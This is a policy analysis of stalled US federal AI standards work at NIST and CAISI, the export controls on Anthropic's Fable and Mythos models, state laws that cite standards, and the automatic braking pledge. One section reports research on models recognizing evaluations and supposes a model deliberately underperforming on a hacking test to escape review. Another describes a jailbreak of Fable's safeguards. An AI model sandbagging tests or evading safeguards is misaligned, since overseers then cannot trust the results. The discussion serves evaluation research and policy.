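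CAISI is the exception to the cuts. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes only one program increase, which includes 34 new posts for the center.

A staff shortage plausibly explains why some of NIST's drafts have been slow. The Cyber AI Profile, for example, was still under review in November 2026, eleven months after its preliminary draft. But no official seems to have blamed the staff cuts for the delay, and the laboratory's director said that the administration's priorities, which include AI, would get enough resources.

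A lack of money does not explain the halt to CAISI's public reports. The center had already done the tests, and withholding a finished report saves almost nothing. In its budget request, NIST set a target of eight published reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money it requested, and four without it. The White House was asking Congress to pay for more public reports in the same year its officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing them. The center is known to have published four assessments in fiscal 2026, two of them after the reported instruction.

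### Rivalry between agencies

A dispute between agencies may have contributed to the halt at CAISI. According to Görgen, the Washington Post reported in May that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should control model testing. Some of the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources saw the halt as a bid for control.

Two later episodes are consistent with this. Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions to restrict Anthropic's models and delay OpenAI's. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that when the White House launched Gold Eagle in July, it named the Commerce Department as a participant but left out CAISI. The second is weak evidence because Gold Eagle handles software flaws, while CAISI tests models.

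Rivalry between agencies doesn't explain why NIST never finished the misuse guideline. No other agency is known to have wanted to write it, and NIST could have continued the work alone.

### Company lobbying

The lobbying explanation only partly fits the order that Trump declined to sign on May 21, 2026. Sacks won a brief delay and a shorter access period, but the rest of the text barely changed.

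In most of the six cases, companies tried to change what a standard required but did not interfere with the process itself. Industry support was clearest for CAISI. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, and several of OpenAI's competitors volunteered their models for testing. Trade associations also asked the Commerce Department to keep the core of the AI RMF, and technology companies lobbied for the 2024 Senate bill that would have established AISI in law.

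Lobbying totals are a poor guide to what companies want. Görgen reports that Anthropic's first-quarter lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in 2025 to $1.6 million in 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, Anthropic's chief executive has called for pacing the development of new models, so some of that money may have paid for lobbying in favor of stricter rules.

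### Fear of losing ground to China

Trump himself gave this reason for the May postponement in front of reporters, so it is better documented than the explanations that come from unnamed officials, though it may not have been the main reason.

The same fear should have led to more CAISI reports. Nearly all of the center's public assessments were about Chinese models, and NIST's budget request cited the need to analyze them as one reason to expand the center. In July officials were debating whether to restrict Chinese models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Published tests would have been useful in that debate.

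### The limits of evaluation science

NIST wrote in 2019 that standardization of AI safety was still in its formative stages. Research since 2025 has made parts of the problem look harder.

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well they do it, using 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. Two of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. The team showed each transcript to a model and asked it up to five questions about where the transcript came from. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. Because models respond differently to different wordings, the team first tried 20 questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the set that worked best for each model.

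AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and within each of the three closed-model companies the newest model did best.

These figures warrant caution. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11 percent of the variation in scores on the real transcripts, because every judge thought one Claude model's transcripts looked more like real use. The team corrected for part of this. The study also measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, which is different from whether they think about it unprompted.

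The worry for standards is that a model will behave differently once it recognizes a test. Suppose a model could complete sixty of the hundred break-in tasks on the simulated water plant but recognizes the simulation and deliberately completes only twenty. It might then escape review under the June 2026 order.

Evidence is mixed on how often models behave differently because they recognize a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally to suppress its stated awareness of being tested, which in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave. Similar experiments on other models found effects that varied in size and direction, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language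 Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to have recognized the evaluation. Testers can't settle the question by reading what models write, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

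Scores also depend on the setup. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, reviewed hundreds of logs, the step-by-step records of what agents did, and found that small changes to prompts, tools or computing budgets could reverse a reported result. Giving an agent a missing tool often raised its score by more than 10 percent, and a scoring bug in one benchmark had made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16 percent worse than it was. Other scores were too high because some agents tested on hacking challenges had found the answers on blogs.

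In a case study, Kirgis and colleagues examined a benchmark in which agents handle airline customers' requests. It measures how often an agent completes a task in all five attempts. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time will succeed five times in a row only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Errors and ambiguities in the tasks made the benchmark understate the agents' performance on this measure by nearly 50 percent.

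A correct final answer can also hide a mistake made along the way, a problem Kapoor illustrated to AP with a flight booking. In the water-plant test, two models might both complete a task while one also deletes the utility's backup files. A score that counts only completed tasks would rate them equally. Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to examine the logs as well, which costs less than running more tests but still takes time and judgment.

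This difficulty could explain why the misuse guideline, which asked developers to measure dangerous capabilities, was still a draft when NIST finished three other documents on time. It doesn't explain why the AI RMF revision stalled, since that requires editing but no experiments, or the fate of Biden's reporting rule, whose main trigger was a count of arithmetic operations.

### Standards-making against model releases

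NIST took 546 days to write the AI RMF, from its first public notice on July 29, 2021, to publication on January 26, 2023. An equally long process begun on October 22, 2024, when Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have ended on April 21, 2026. Over those 18 months, Mythos became the frontier model in hacking, replacing models that solved about a third of AISI's public challenges.

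Regulation was no faster. The Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule 317 days after Biden signed the order and had not finished it when Trump revoked the order 131 days later.

Meanwhile, in 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 17.

Testing can keep up with this schedule. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out 31 days after the model's release, and its joint assessment with the UK institute of Kimi K3 took six days. The UK institute also published findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Drafting a document, collecting comments and getting superiors to approve it take much longer than testing.

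Testing against standards can be slow even when the science is mature. NIST has checked encryption products against published standards for decades, yet its 30 most recent validations took an average of 348 days each. Staff had to review hundreds of pages of documents manually. CyberScoop reported that the program's manager told a federal advisory board the queue would be in much better shape if NIST hadn't lost staff, so some of the delay comes from a lack of money.

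One way to cope is to standardize the parts of a test that change slowly. The hundred water-plant tasks might be too easy within a year, but a requirement to report the number of attempts, list the tools and keep the logs would probably last much longer. CAISI's guidance on benchmarks takes roughly this approach, but it has been a draft since January 2026.

### Were some of the halts right?

Ending work that is premature or addresses the wrong problem can be a sound decision. NIST warned in 2019 that an early standard can lock in a mistaken understanding of the technology. The misuse guideline addressed people who deliberately use models to cause harm, so a final version in early 2025 would have offered little help with the break-ins of 2026, when models entered outside systems without being told to. If a 90-day review would have delayed releases, as Sacks feared, the May postponement improved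 the June order.

The June 2025 change from AISI to CAISI also looks more like a redirection than a halt. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the new center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Kratsios argued in January 2026 that CAISI should concentrate on standards, because NIST does them well and they help industries adopt AI. That June, City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, judged that CAISI had the right focus and needed more capacity. By then the center had completed dozens of evaluations, including those done as AISI. But many of NIST's drafts on testing and securing AI remain unfinished, which is odd if standards are the priority.

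This defense works best where officials gave reasons. Trump's White House publicly explained why it revoked Biden's order, and Trump gave at least a vague reason for the May postponement. Nobody has explained the halt to CAISI's reports or the silence about the misuse guideline. If NIST concluded that the guideline was premature or aimed at the wrong problem, it could have told developers so in a one-page notice.

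## What a halt changes in practice

When federal standards work stops, the effects depend on who was relying on it. A few effects are already documented, but most are predictions, partly because the state laws that cite federal or national standards are new.

### Developers

The largest developers have lost little so far. CAISI's testing agreements with five companies appear to remain in force. In June 2026, after officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, its researchers tested new safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". According to NIST, CAISI had also signed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined, and there is no report that it ended.

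CAISI seems to have published nothing about the Fable test, so the only account of it comes from the company whose product passed. This hurts careful developers, because customers have less reason to trust a good result when they have only the company's word for it. A developer with a bad result benefits, since it can choose not to report it.

Nobody has measured what developers lose without a published benchmark, but the loss probably falls mostly on small ones. Suppose a startup trains a model that is good at hacking. If the government published the water-plant test, the startup could run it, see that its model completes sixty of the hundred tasks, and add safeguards before release. Without the test, the startup has to build its own, and customers can't compare the startup's score with other developers' scores. Customers can't compare scores for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models either, but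 those companies get private feedback from government testers.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how a government decision can go when there is no public safety standard to base it on.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

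On June 12, Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

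Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department uses such letters fairly regularly, for example to stop a chipmaker from selling to a specific Chinese customer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the Anthropic letter:

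- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export regulation lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

The department had never used either power in this way. An earlier rule covered models' weights, but the letter seemed to treat the models themselves as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill in Congress would grant the power over remote access that the letter relied on. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, while the letter applied to every foreigner. Mayer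 Brown did think the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to set aside the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable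 came back on July 1, after 19 days.

There is no evidence that the halt to CAISI's reports caused any of this. The center's director was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, but Transformer judged that the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president. It reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent and chief of staff Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access.

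### Would a public standard have helped?

Anthropic complained that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. When it repeated Amazon's work using other models, three of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new.

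But Anthropic chose the comparisons and had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem. The comparisons also don't address the risk that, because Fable and Mythos share a model, a gap in Fable's safeguards could expose the much more dangerous abilities underneath. Officials had reason to worry about that, although Anthropic says this gap didn't expose them.

A public standard would have given both sides the same test to argue about. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how little skill it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. A jailbreak that was already circulating online and made a model break into any water plant on the first try would score high on all four. By Anthropic's own figures, the Amazon technique would score low on how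 much it adds to existing tools.

Officials could still have ignored such a score, because their power came from export law, but they would have found it harder to treat companies differently without explaining why. Just Security noted that it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic, and suggested that the department publish guidance on the threat and what a developer must do to remove it. Mayer Brown suggested a published export control with technical thresholds, so that other developers would at least know what worries the government.

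### State laws that cite standards

The four best-known state AI laws would react very differently to a stalled federal document.

| State | What the law relies on | If NIST leaves its text alone | If NIST rewrites its text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | The latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, or another recognized framework | The 2024 profile still counts | The new version counts immediately |
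| Colorado | Apparently no outside framework, since the 2026 repeal | No effect | No effect |
| California | "National standards" in general, plus any federal incident-reporting document the state accepts | Developers explain how they use what exists | The state must stop accepting an incident-reporting document that becomes too weak |
| New York | The same as California | The same | The same |

Texas has the clearest safe harbor. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. A company can face a penalty of up to $200,000 for a violation it can't cure. But a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review is not liable if it substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's profile or with another recognized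 framework.

Suppose a Texas hospital's internal review finds that a manager deliberately set up the language model it uses for triage to rank patients of one ethnic group lower. The hospital would have a defense if it had been following the profile.

A frozen profile makes that defense easy to plan for but less useful to patients. The text dates from July 2024, so in 2027 a hospital could earn protection by following advice that predates most AI agents. If NIST only deletes passages from the profile, as the White House told it to do with the AI RMF, a hospital that follows the old version will almost certainly comply with the new one. If NIST adds requirements, the hospital could lose its defense on the day of publication, because the provision sets no grace period. If NIST withdrew the profile, lawyers could argue over whether a withdrawn text is still the most recent version, so a cautious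 hospital would switch to another framework.

The Texas safe harbor depends only partly on NIST. A company that finds a violation through red-teaming or a complaint has the same protection without having to follow any framework.

Colorado is the only state where companies have demonstrably lost a safe harbor tied to NIST, and NIST did not cause the loss. The state's 2024 AI act named both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, as frameworks that could support a defense. Colorado repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), industry had complained about the burden and xAI had sued. The replacement drops the duty to run a risk-management program and instead requires companies to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about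 them, and to offer a human review if the decision goes against them. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that it also removes the old defenses. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

A company that adopted the AI RMF only because of Colorado's AI law has wasted some money, though its risk management may still have improved.

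California and New York regulate frontier developers, and neither law names NIST. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework that describes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented this duty to explain under the heading of transparency. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same wording in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

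Suppose a developer has to explain how it keeps a model from escaping the water-plant test. If there is no national standard for containing agents, the developer can truthfully write that it has none to incorporate and that it follows industry practice, which AI companies largely decide. So when NIST leaves a draft unfinished, the companies end up deciding some of what these state laws require of them, instead of a public agency. The states can still penalize a large developer that breaks its own framework.

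Both laws also have a safe harbor for incident reporting. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. Each state may let developers follow a federal law or guidance document instead, if it is at least as strict. A company that chooses this option and then doesn't follow the federal document breaks state law, so even voluntary guidance would become binding on it. If the federal document later became too weak, the state would have to cancel the arrangement. This is a better design than Texas's, where the safe harbor changes whenever NIST revises its text.

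No public federal document seems ready for this role, since NIST's work on AI incidents is at an early stage and the bills that would require reporting haven't passed. If nothing changes, states will still get their reports, but developers will have the inconvenience of meeting each state's reporting rules separately.

### Federal buyers

CAISI's agreement on USAi is with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. GSA wanted clearer and more consistent tests. The agreement, announced in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, makes CAISI the technical adviser for USAi. CAISI is to choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests, according to MeriTalk. ExecutiveGov adds that it will help develop guidelines for assessing a system before agencies deploy it and tools for measuring how well it works afterward.

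No one has documented any harm to this arrangement. CAISI can give its results to another agency without publishing them, so the halt probably affects federal buyers least. A county hospital that can't log in to USAi depends much more on public reports.

If CAISI stopped giving guidance altogether, agencies would still have some instructions. In an April 2025 memo, OMB told them to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it afterward, but let them choose the tests. They would also have the AI RMF, NIST's drafts and whatever results the vendor supplied. FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, would still check whether a vendor protects its data, but not whether a triage model ranks patients correctly.

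A halt would probably lead agencies to duplicate each other's work. A veterans' hospital and an Army hospital might buy the same triage model, test it on different records with different scoring, and reach opposite conclusions without knowing why. This is plausible because agencies were in roughly this position before the agreement, and GSA's complaint about inconsistency suggests they were dissatisfied with it.

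### Researchers and the public

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares AI testing with car safety testing. Government engineers crash cars into walls, publish the data and use it to set national standards. Car buyers can look up the results, and engineers at rival companies can study them.

CAISI named its benchmarks and explained how it weighted them, so critics could dispute its estimate of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged. A hospital considering one of DeepSeek's earlier models could check CAISI's published reports to see how easily attackers could hijack it. Repeated reports also let researchers follow a trend, provided the tests stay similar.

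The classified benchmarks under the June order give outsiders much less information. Even if the NSA's decision on a model leaked, outsiders would learn only whether the model had crossed the threshold on a test, without knowing the threshold or the test. They couldn't tell whether it had barely crossed the threshold, whether the testers had given it enough attempts, or whether a safer competing model was available.

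Secret tests are also harder to correct. Researchers found the scoring bug that penalized Claude Sonnet 4.5 by examining the logs. A similar bug in the NSA's tests could go unnoticed for years because few people will see them.

In classified testing, evaluators can use unpatched flaws and intelligence about how foreign hackers work, neither of which belongs in a public report. They may well learn more about a model than CAISI could publish, but a water utility or a university laboratory can't use their findings unless someone declassifies them.

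In June, analysts told The Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by Hindustan Times, that CAISI would probably stop sharing with outside researchers if security agencies gained more control. The two July assessments of Chinese models show that sharing didn't stop entirely, and separate reports on American models had ended long before the halt.

Private evaluators do some of the testing when a government process halts. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select. The UK institute's work makes "entirely" too strong, but the general point is fair. The Associated Press reports that the big developers can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. Without a government report for comparison, readers have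 little way of knowing when that has happened.

### Can other countries fill the gap?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to replacing the missing American guidelines. It was published in July 2025 and gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to define which risks they will not accept, assess each model before release, usually bring in outside evaluators, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. If a model seriously disrupted a European water plant, the developer would have two days to file a first report.

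OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, but it still has to comply with the act by other means. These companies tend to sell much the same models everywhere, so Americans get some benefit from European checks. But the detailed reports go to the AI Office in confidence, so they are of little use to an American hospital looking for test results. Developers also set their own limits on risk, subject to the AI Office's judgment of whether they are adequate.

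Europe's technical standards are late as well. In 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for "high-risk" AI systems by April 2025. Once the EU formally recognizes such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the EU's AI Act that it covers. The bodies missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready. Emergency triage systems are on the EU's high-risk list, so a European hospital has been waiting for much the same guidance as an American one. The delay also suggests that American politics isn't the only reason AI standards stall, since the European bodies had a legal mandate and a deadline.

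ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Unlike the AI RMF, it lets an outside auditor certify a company. It is a standard for management systems, so the auditor checks whether the company has policies, assigns responsibility and reviews its risks. The standard doesn't test or limit a model's abilities. Anthropic had held a certificate since January 2025 when it disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into outside systems. That disclosure didn't contradict the certificate, which never covered whether a test network would contain a model. For a Texas company worried about NIST's profile, though, ISO/IEC 42001 is an obvious candidate for "another" recognized framework.

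The UK AI Security Institute's reports are the best substitute for CAISI's public reports, because the institute still publishes findings on American models. It also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so its results can reach the people who defend water plants there. Transformer notes that the institute has an agreement with CAISI to share research and testing. According to NIST, an international network of such institutes, including CAISI, has published a list of key practices for measuring AI systems.

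The UK institute cannot replace an American standard, however. A report on one model's hacking score doesn't give a developer instructions or a Texas court a framework to apply. The institute also lacks regulatory powers, so American companies let it test their models voluntarily. It has also withheld results, as it did with its biology tests in 2024. Like CAISI, it is a government body, so British ministers could decide to keep its reports private.

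## Voluntary or government-led standards

A developer can ignore the AI RMF, which the government wrote, or the Accord, which six companies signed, without breaking a federal law. Who writes a standard is therefore a separate issue from whether anyone has to follow it, though people often conflate the two when debating voluntary and government-led standards. Car safety and cybersecurity have a much longer record on both issues than AI does.

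### The case for voluntary standards

Companies can usually agree among themselves faster than an agency can write a rule. The Accord's signatories settled on their first deadlines 65 days after signing, while the Commerce Department took 317 days just to propose its AI reporting rule. David Sacks, the best-known holder of this view, pushed for a shorter government review in the June 2026 order and worries mainly about losing time to China.

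Voluntary standards also draw on people who know the technology. The engineers who understand how a model might break out of a test network mostly work for developers, and a government that pays much less will struggle to hire them.

A private group can also replace a bad test quickly, whereas an agency that had written the water-plant tasks into a regulation would need another round of proposals and comments to change them.

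Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, supports testing but finds mandatory licensing of new models "deeply concerning", according to CyberScoop. He also warned that the administration shouldn't use the June order to punish companies for political reasons. The export controls on Anthropic's models make this a serious worry, but the Commerce Department didn't need a licensing law to impose them. A statute with clear criteria and a right of appeal might protect companies better than a voluntary system in which officials can pressure them in private.

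### The case for government-led standards

A company that writes its own test has an incentive to write one it can pass. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that letting AI companies police their own models weakens independent checks on systems that can cause real harm.

Competition may keep even well-meaning companies from being cautious on their own. Suppose five developers each delay a new model by two months to fix its safeguards, and a sixth releases immediately. The sixth wins customers from the others while still benefiting from any public trust they have built. Next time, some of the five will skip the delay. All six might prefer a rule that made everyone wait, but none of them can impose one on the others.

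The government also knows things that private testers don't, such as which flaws foreign hackers are exploiting. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to advanced models, according to Görgen. Senator Mark Warner praised the decision to involve the NSA but said he would watch for officials using the partnerships to pressure companies into changing their products or terms of service.

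Görgen objects to treating all government testing alike. The Food and Drug Administration takes public comments on its rules, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court. Intelligence agencies normally do none of this. Classified tests can draw on secret knowledge but lack most of the checks that lead people to trust a regulator.

Finally, a government can enforce its rules. A carmaker can't legally sell a new car that fails a federal safety standard, but nobody can block a model's release on the grounds that its developer broke the Accord.

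### The 2016 braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras, radar or other sensors to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. It is a good test of the arguments because it has had both a voluntary standard and a binding one.

In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the American market pledged to make automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard on nearly all new cars and light trucks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had negotiated the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Under the terms in IIHS (2016), carmakers had to equip vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds by the production year starting in September 2022, and somewhat heavier ones three years later. They also had to report their progress every year, and the reports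 were public.

The performance requirement was low. In track tests at 12 and 25 mph, the system had to cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both. A car that slowed from 25 mph to 15 before hitting the target would pass. That reduction still helps, because a moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed. Slowing from 25 mph to 15 removes 64 percent of the energy, while slowing from 60 to 50 removes only 31 percent.

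Four carmakers had met the pledge by 2019, ten by 2020, twelve by 2021 and fifteen by 2022. The last five finished in the production year that ended in August 2023, on time, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Several had left it late:

| Carmaker | Share of light vehicles with AEB, 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 73% | 98% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 75% | 99% |
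| Maserati | 71% | 96% |
| Porsche | 70% | 96% |
| Kia | 94% | 100% |

Stellantis had made a similar jump a year earlier, from 43 percent of its vehicles in 2021, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022), to more than 95 percent the next year. Companies could free-ride for years, and in 2020 five of the 20 had automatic emergency braking on fewer than half their vehicles (IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020)). The approaching deadline and public reports naming each company probably did much to end the free-riding. Progress was worse on pickups and vans between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds, which had a later deadline. By 2023, General Motors had equipped just 6 percent of those.

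### How many crashes did the pledge prevent?

In 2016 IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025. In 2023 it raised the estimate to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries, partly because newer research had found that AEB with a collision warning cut rear-end crashes by 50 percent rather than 40 percent. Both projections depend on a guess about how many carmakers would have installed AEB without the pledge. The projected reductions are also small compared with the 2.2 million rear-end crashes that police recorded in 2019 alone, because new cars replace old ones slowly.

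There is better evidence that automatic emergency braking (AEB) works than that the pledge contributed to its success. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes a study that matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports on 21.2 million crashes. AEB cut front-to-rear crashes by 46 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. The systems improved while no federal rule required them. The pledge didn't require that improvement either, so some of the credit may belong to competition and to IIHS's safety ratings. In 2023, IIHS added a nighttime pedestrian test to the requirements for its top award without waiting for a regulation.

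Systems designed to detect pedestrians were much less effective, reducing crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9 percent. The pledge had no pedestrian requirement, although 6,272 pedestrians died in traffic in 2019, compared with 1,798 people in rear-end crashes.

Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had warned in the Associated Press' *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (2016) that the standard was too low to save many lives. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) made much the same criticism, explaining that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur at speeds above 25 mph, which the pledge didn't cover.

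### The binding rule and its delay

In November 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require automatic emergency braking, and the agency issued the rule in May 2024. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The systems must also start braking for a vehicle at up to 90 mph and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. Most carmakers had until September 2029 to comply.

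Some of the people who had run the pledge also wanted the rule. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, welcomed it and complained only that it gave carmakers too much time (Carrier Management, 2024). Consumer Reports, which had helped monitor the pledge, supported the rule because performance still "varies widely" between systems (Consumer Reports' *NHTSA Protects Consumer Safety, Leaves Strong Automatic Emergency Braking Rule Intact*).

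The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, but the agency left it largely unchanged. The group sued in January 2025. A month later the Trump administration asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the rule, and the case has been on hold since (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. The agency had tested 2025 models and found that current systems struggle at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). NHTSA also feared that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not legally sell them (Land Line's *NHTSA*). The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change.

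John Bozzella, head of the carmakers' group, says the current rule would make cars brake unpredictably, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters story. Safety advocates call the proposed extension unnecessary. Based on NHTSA's 2024 figures, two more years without the rule would eventually lead to more than 700 additional deaths, minus any that carmakers prevent by meeting the standard early. But that estimate assumes the systems would work as well as NHTSA expected in 2024, which the agency now doubts.

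In 2016 NHTSA expected the pledge to be three years faster than a regulation. Going by the deadlines, the pledge was at least six years earlier. But it took almost seven and a half years from announcement to completion, while the rule, which sets a far more demanding standard, would take less than eight from Congress's order to the 2029 deadline. Much of the rule's delay comes from its late start, and the pledge may have contributed to that. Consumer groups petitioned for a mandatory rule in January 2016, and NHTSA turned them down a year later, partly because it already had the pledge.

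### How many lives have mandatory standards saved?

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* reports that federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. This estimate, the agency's latest, covers seat belts, air bags, electronic stability control and the other technologies associated with its standards.

The agency's own report, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), is more careful. It credits the technologies with saving 860,000 lives, and attributes 552,174 of those (64 percent) to the standards and the rest to carmakers that installed the equipment voluntarily.

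The estimate starts with crash records. Statisticians compare how often people die in cars with and without a given technology, then work backward from the deaths that occurred. If *D* people died in cars with a device that cuts the risk of death by a fraction *e*, the device saved

*D* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

lives. For example, if 80 people died in cars with a device that cuts the risk by 20 percent, 100 would have died without it, so the device saved 20.

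The researchers then divided the benefits between voluntary adoption and the standards. For each standard, they found the share of new cars that already met it in the last model year that began before NHTSA published its proposal. They counted that share as voluntary in every later year and attributed any further increase to the standard. If 30 percent of cars had a device before the proposal and all had it a few years later, they credited the standard with 70 percent of the device's benefits from then on.

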